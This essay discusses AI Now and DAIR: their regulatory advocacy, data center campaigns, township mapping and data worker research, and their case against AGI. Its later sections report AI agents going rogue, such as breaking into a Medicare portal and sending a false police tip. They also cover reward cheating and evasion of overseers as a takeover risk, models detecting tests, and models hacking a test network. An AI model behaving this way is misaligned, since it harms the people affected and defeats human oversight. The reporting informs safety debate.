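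AI Now's best access to government came in November 2021, when Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, appointed Whittaker, Kak and Myers West as advisers on AI. The appointments were open to the objection that a regulator should not take advice on an industry from people who campaign against it. Amazon and Facebook had already asked Khan to withdraw from matters involving them because of her earlier criticism, and a federal judge rejected Facebook's argument for her withdrawal in January 2022. Unlike advisers from a technology company, AI Now's leaders had no products to protect, but they had a settled view of what the commission should do.

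The effect of their advice is hard to judge. In December 2023 the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, and in 2024 it opened the inquiry into cloud deals that led to the staff report. Both actions fit AI Now's programme, but all three advisers had left by the spring of 2023, and Khan had wanted to restrain large technology companies long before she appointed them.

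The institute's staff also testify to legislatures. In May 2025 Kak spoke to a House committee against a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, according to the AI Now Institute. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had also opposed it, so AI Now cannot take much of the credit. Other staff have testified to the Philadelphia City Council and a House subcommittee on worker protection, according to the institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*.

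### The data center campaign

Data centers give local governments a way to act on AI Now's argument. A town has no say over how OpenAI trains a model, but it may be able to refuse a building permit for a data center. In April 2026 the institute published a toolkit of state and local policies to stop what it calls rampant data center expansion. That August it helped run a workshop, *You Passed a Data Center Moratorium; Now What?!* (2026), for communities that had already paused construction and wanted lasting rules.

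In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended their construction for a year, as Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reported. During the pause, which covers projects that use more than 50 megawatts, the state will review their effects on the environment. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, which would pause projects above 20 megawatts and set renewable energy and labour standards for those above 5. The bill's supporters worry that a later governor could cancel Hochul's order.

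AI Now and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation, took up the bill at their People's AI Assembly, held at Webster Hall in Manhattan on 19 October 2026. The speakers included Khan and the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy. When the actress Ilana Glazer asked Mayor Zohran Mamdani whether he would press Hochul to sign the bill, he said yes (Yildirim, 2026, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*).

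Mamdani's public promise is one of the few results that can be traced directly to an AI Now event. The bill itself has other origins. The New York State Senate describes a campaign for a three-year pause by the legislators Kristen Gonzalez, Liz Krueger and Anna Kelles, with support from the environmental group Food and Water Watch and more than 100 advocates. Mamdani, as a mayor, also cannot sign a state bill. It was still on its way to Hochul's desk in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

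The institute lost in Congress when it opposed a bill to speed up permits for power lines, pipelines and other infrastructure. *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), published on 13 November, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The institute also objected that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in return for token protection for electricity customers.

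"Bailout" is an imprecise word for a law that speeds up permits and is supposed to charge data centers more. But *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) agrees that it is a data center bill, because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them. The complaint about local control is partly right, though the act doesn't let the federal government overrule a town that refuses a data center. *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the act limits lawsuits over permits and gives federal officials more authority over large transmission lines, and that critics say it weakens tribes' role in protecting historic sites.

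The dispute over electricity bills is harder to settle. The act requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their power and the grid upgrades they need. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports an estimate cited by Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the act's sponsors, that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, told congressional staff that customers would gain little or nothing. Environmental groups also disagreed. The Sierra Club opposed the bill, while the climate group Evergreen Action defended it in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). Much depends on the rules that regulators now have to write.

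Six days after AI Now's statement, the Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33. The House then passed it by 249 to 176. Most House Democrats voted against it, but 46 supported it, as did 15 Democratic senators, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026.

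## DAIR's community research and its case against building AGI

DAIR shares AI Now's view that a few companies have too much power over AI, but it devotes more of its effort to showing how researchers could work differently. Its staff think researchers should begin with the people a system affects, pay them for what they know and build small tools for a stated purpose. The staff reject "parachute research", in which outsiders drop into a community, collect data for their own benefit and leave. In Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving the Māori language, and said DAIR had tried to adopt some of its practices.

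### A map of the townships

Apartheid governments in South Africa forced Black, Indian and mixed-race people out of the cities and into townships on the outskirts. The census puts townships and rich suburbs in the same category, "formal residential". This hides the townships' needs when the government uses the census to allocate spending, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR researcher who grew up in a township, led a project to tell townships and suburbs apart.

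*Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of 6,768 satellite images of South Africa from 2006 to 2017. The team labelled the 550 images from 2011, the year of the government's land-use map. Ten graduate students, at least one from each province, reviewed 1,655 places classified on the map as formal residential and marked the townships, often after asking relatives. A place counted as a township if three students agreed that it was one, or if one student marked it and a source such as Wikipedia confirmed it.

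The researchers then added the locations of about 12.5 million buildings and trained image-recognition models to sort the land into wealthy areas, non-wealthy areas, non-residential buildings and land without buildings. They did this on a student's budget, while a US project had spent $1.3 million mapping an area about a seventh as large.

Land without buildings makes up 97.6 per cent of the labelled pixels, so a program that called everything empty would nearly always be right and would still be useless. The researchers therefore also used a measure called Cohen's kappa:

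κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model agrees with the labels, and p_e is how often it would agree by chance. The useless program would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. When the researchers trained on eight provinces and tested on the ninth, the better of their two models averaged 0.77. That is good agreement, though the labels partly depend on what students and their relatives remembered about 2011.

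The project's findings about change over time are much weaker. Sefala and colleagues compared the 2011 labels for Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, with a model's predictions for 2017. They estimated that about 60 per cent of newly developed land had become wealthy neighbourhoods and about 30 per cent non-wealthy ones, but they had no 2017 labels to check these estimates against. The same comparison implies that only about 45 per cent of the land in wealthy neighbourhoods in 2011 was still wealthy in 2017. So much change is hard to believe, and part of it probably comes from errors caused by, for example, the difference in sharpness between the two sets of images.

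The map also doesn't show what any household earns. It classifies all farms as wealthy and all townships as non-wealthy, although some township families now have money. It is mainly useful for showing where the townships are. In January 2024 DAIR gave the data to the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African research body that uses it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. It is unknown whether any township has received more money as a result.

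Insurers, lenders or police could use the same map against poor neighbourhoods, so DAIR allows only non-commercial use and asks applicants to fill in a form. It also invites people to report wrong labels. The project is older than DAIR, and Google paid for part of it with a research award and computing credits.

### Data workers as researchers

Data workers are paid to label, check or moderate the material used to train and run AI systems. Many work for outsourcing firms under agreements that forbid them to talk about the job. DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the Technical University of Berlin launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in July 2024 to let some of them investigate their own workplaces.

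In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe how the project worked. The organisers hired 25 workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, for 50 to 70 hours each. They paid €35 an hour, which is what a new researcher earns at a German university. Each worker chose a question, learned research methods, interviewed colleagues and decided how to present the results. Local lawyers checked everything before publication. The workers own the 21 reports, films, podcasts and comics they made, which describe wage theft, insecure jobs, psychological damage and sexual violence.

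Three people in Germany who moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for the outsourcing company Telus Digital made a podcast. They disguised their voices but named Telus and Meta despite their non-disclosure agreements. Milagros Miceli, who leads the project, later read their demands at a hearing in the European Parliament.

Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator for the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women she had worked with. Ranta learned that some dismissed workers could not afford to leave Kenya. The organisers helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get new passports and fly home. Going back over stories of sexual violence distressed Ranta, and the organisers brought in a trauma therapist.

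The inquiry recruited only workers who were already organising at work. This was safer, because they understand the risks and have allies if an employer retaliates. But they may also be unhappier than most, so the results cannot show how common wage theft or violence is among data workers. The results are better evidence of how particular abuses happen, which an outside survey could easily miss because employees are afraid to speak.

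The method is also openly political. It adapts a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, and the organisers want the research to help workers bargain. When one participant favoured free-market policies, the organisers had to ask whether they had assumed workers would share their views. They also worry that their editing may have diluted what workers wanted to say.

### Why DAIR opposes AGI

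DAIR's case against AGI begins with the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model strings together likely words "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves and so trust fluent text too much. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

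The paper also warned that large models use a lot of energy and that text from the internet over-represents people who already have power. Gebru still makes this point, and in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) she called Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male". Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh the costs before building a model and collect no more data than they can document.

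In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter that cited the paper. The institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated text, but did not share the institute's fear of "powerful digital minds". They blamed present harms on the people and companies that use AI, and wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce.

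Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went on to ask why companies want AGI at all. Their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" traces the goal to seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should improve human bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | Such improvement has no natural limit |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will suddenly transform the world |
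| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines and spread into space |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, especially about AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The welfare of people in the far future matters enormously |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the argument that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other movements are closely connected to it, and that many of their members still rank people by intelligence. The movements have rich supporters, including Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Their followers expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction, which gives each of them a reason to build it before somebody less careful does. Gebru and Torres argue that this leads to systems with no defined purpose that nobody can test properly. *Whose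 Safety?* (2026) builds on their work to argue that the humanity these movements want to save leaves out Black people.

The paper gives good evidence that the same people and money recur across these movements. But an idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and many rationalists and effective altruists want to prevent AGI from being built. The point about testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who include Gebru's former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, also want researchers to give up AGI as the field's main goal. Their reasons are mostly that people disagree about what AGI means and that more specific goals would be easier to justify.

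Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and Bender brought the argument to a wider public in *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They say people who promise utopia and people who fear extinction both exaggerate what the technology can do. They advise readers to ask what task a product automates, who gains from it and whom it may hurt.

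On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (Right Livelihood, *2026 Announcement*, 2026). The next day, in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), she said that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so they can avoid liability under existing laws.

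AI Now reaches a related view through engineering. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, has a background in safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants. Engineers in that field define where a system will operate, list the ways it could cause harm, agree on an acceptable level of risk and collect evidence that the system stays below it. A system that may be used both to write essays and to help choose military targets has no defined operating environment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced these methods with vague substitutes and talk of existential risk, and that this has helped lower the standards for military AI.

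### Are the systems faulty and oversold?

The claim that AI is oversold has become much harder to defend. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November an AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of its two namesakes, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has passed a computer check and human experts understand it.

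The systems have also become good at hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports testing two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. Both broke in without human help in every completed run. They had some advantages, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access. But the institute had not deliberately left a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model never succeeded.

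Bender and colleagues may still be right that language models don't understand what they write, though philosophers can reasonably disagree about that. But whether the models understand is no longer a guide to what they can do, because a proof is correct whether or not its author understands it.

The claim that the systems are faulty has held up much better. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. One of the agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which looks more like an ordinary malfunction. Such incidents support Gebru's view that companies sell unreliable products and should be liable for them. They also support fears of catastrophe, because the Medicare agent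 was both capable and out of control.

Those people's best argument does not require machines to have minds or understand language. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made it at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and the models may learn to get them by cheating instead of doing what people want. A weak model that cheats is a nuisance, but a very capable one could evade its overseers and be impossible to stop. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

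This is also a difficulty for Khlaaf, since established safety engineering assumes that a part behaves in a test much as it will in use. Unlike a valve in a nuclear plant, an AI model can raise the possibility that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of its tests, a new Anthropic model did so in 96 per cent of cases. Khlaaf could fairly reply that an engineer who cannot trust the tests should not approve the system.

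DAIR would probably answer Christiano similarly. Gebru and Torres argue that describing software as if it were a person lets its makers escape blame, and that developers should build only systems with a clear purpose. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument has at least as much reason to want that limit. The two sides disagree mainly about why AGI is dangerous and whether anyone is close to building it.

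### Do warnings of catastrophe serve the companies?

Gebru thinks the warnings imply that only the people giving them can be trusted with AI. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone but AI could. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a related charge that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

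Technology leaders signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its safety standards are voluntary, which supports Gebru's complaint about self-regulation. But some of the leaders who signed it have asked for binding law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

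Gebru had used the same words about eight weeks earlier to accuse the companies of avoiding regulation, whereas Sacks accuses them of seeking it. A company could do both, by signing promises that place little burden on it and backing laws that only large firms can afford to obey. But government power to stop a training run would restrict the biggest developers first, so it would be odd for a company to request it purely for profit.

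Gebru's account is also hard to test, because either selling shares or not selling them could count as evidence for it. She told Duran that the companies had amplified the warnings to sell shares and win defence contracts, and were now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares.

The warnings can hurt the companies too. In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop them from building more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites statements by the companies' own leaders about the threat to humanity. Many people who give such warnings also have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

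### Do they distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines about AI catastrophe, about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI. They then asked how worried participants were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

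This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk stops people worrying about another. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

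The warnings have reached governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe in *AI going rogue?* how the European Commission's president repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament, and how the Commission later chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who fears catastrophe, to chair a group drafting rules for general-purpose AI. Yet the EU passed its ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces during the same period, so the warnings about extinction did not keep emotion recognition off its agenda.

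Critics also say that the warnings increase hype and investment, which then harm people today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear.

People who fear catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take more interest in AI policy, found that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did.
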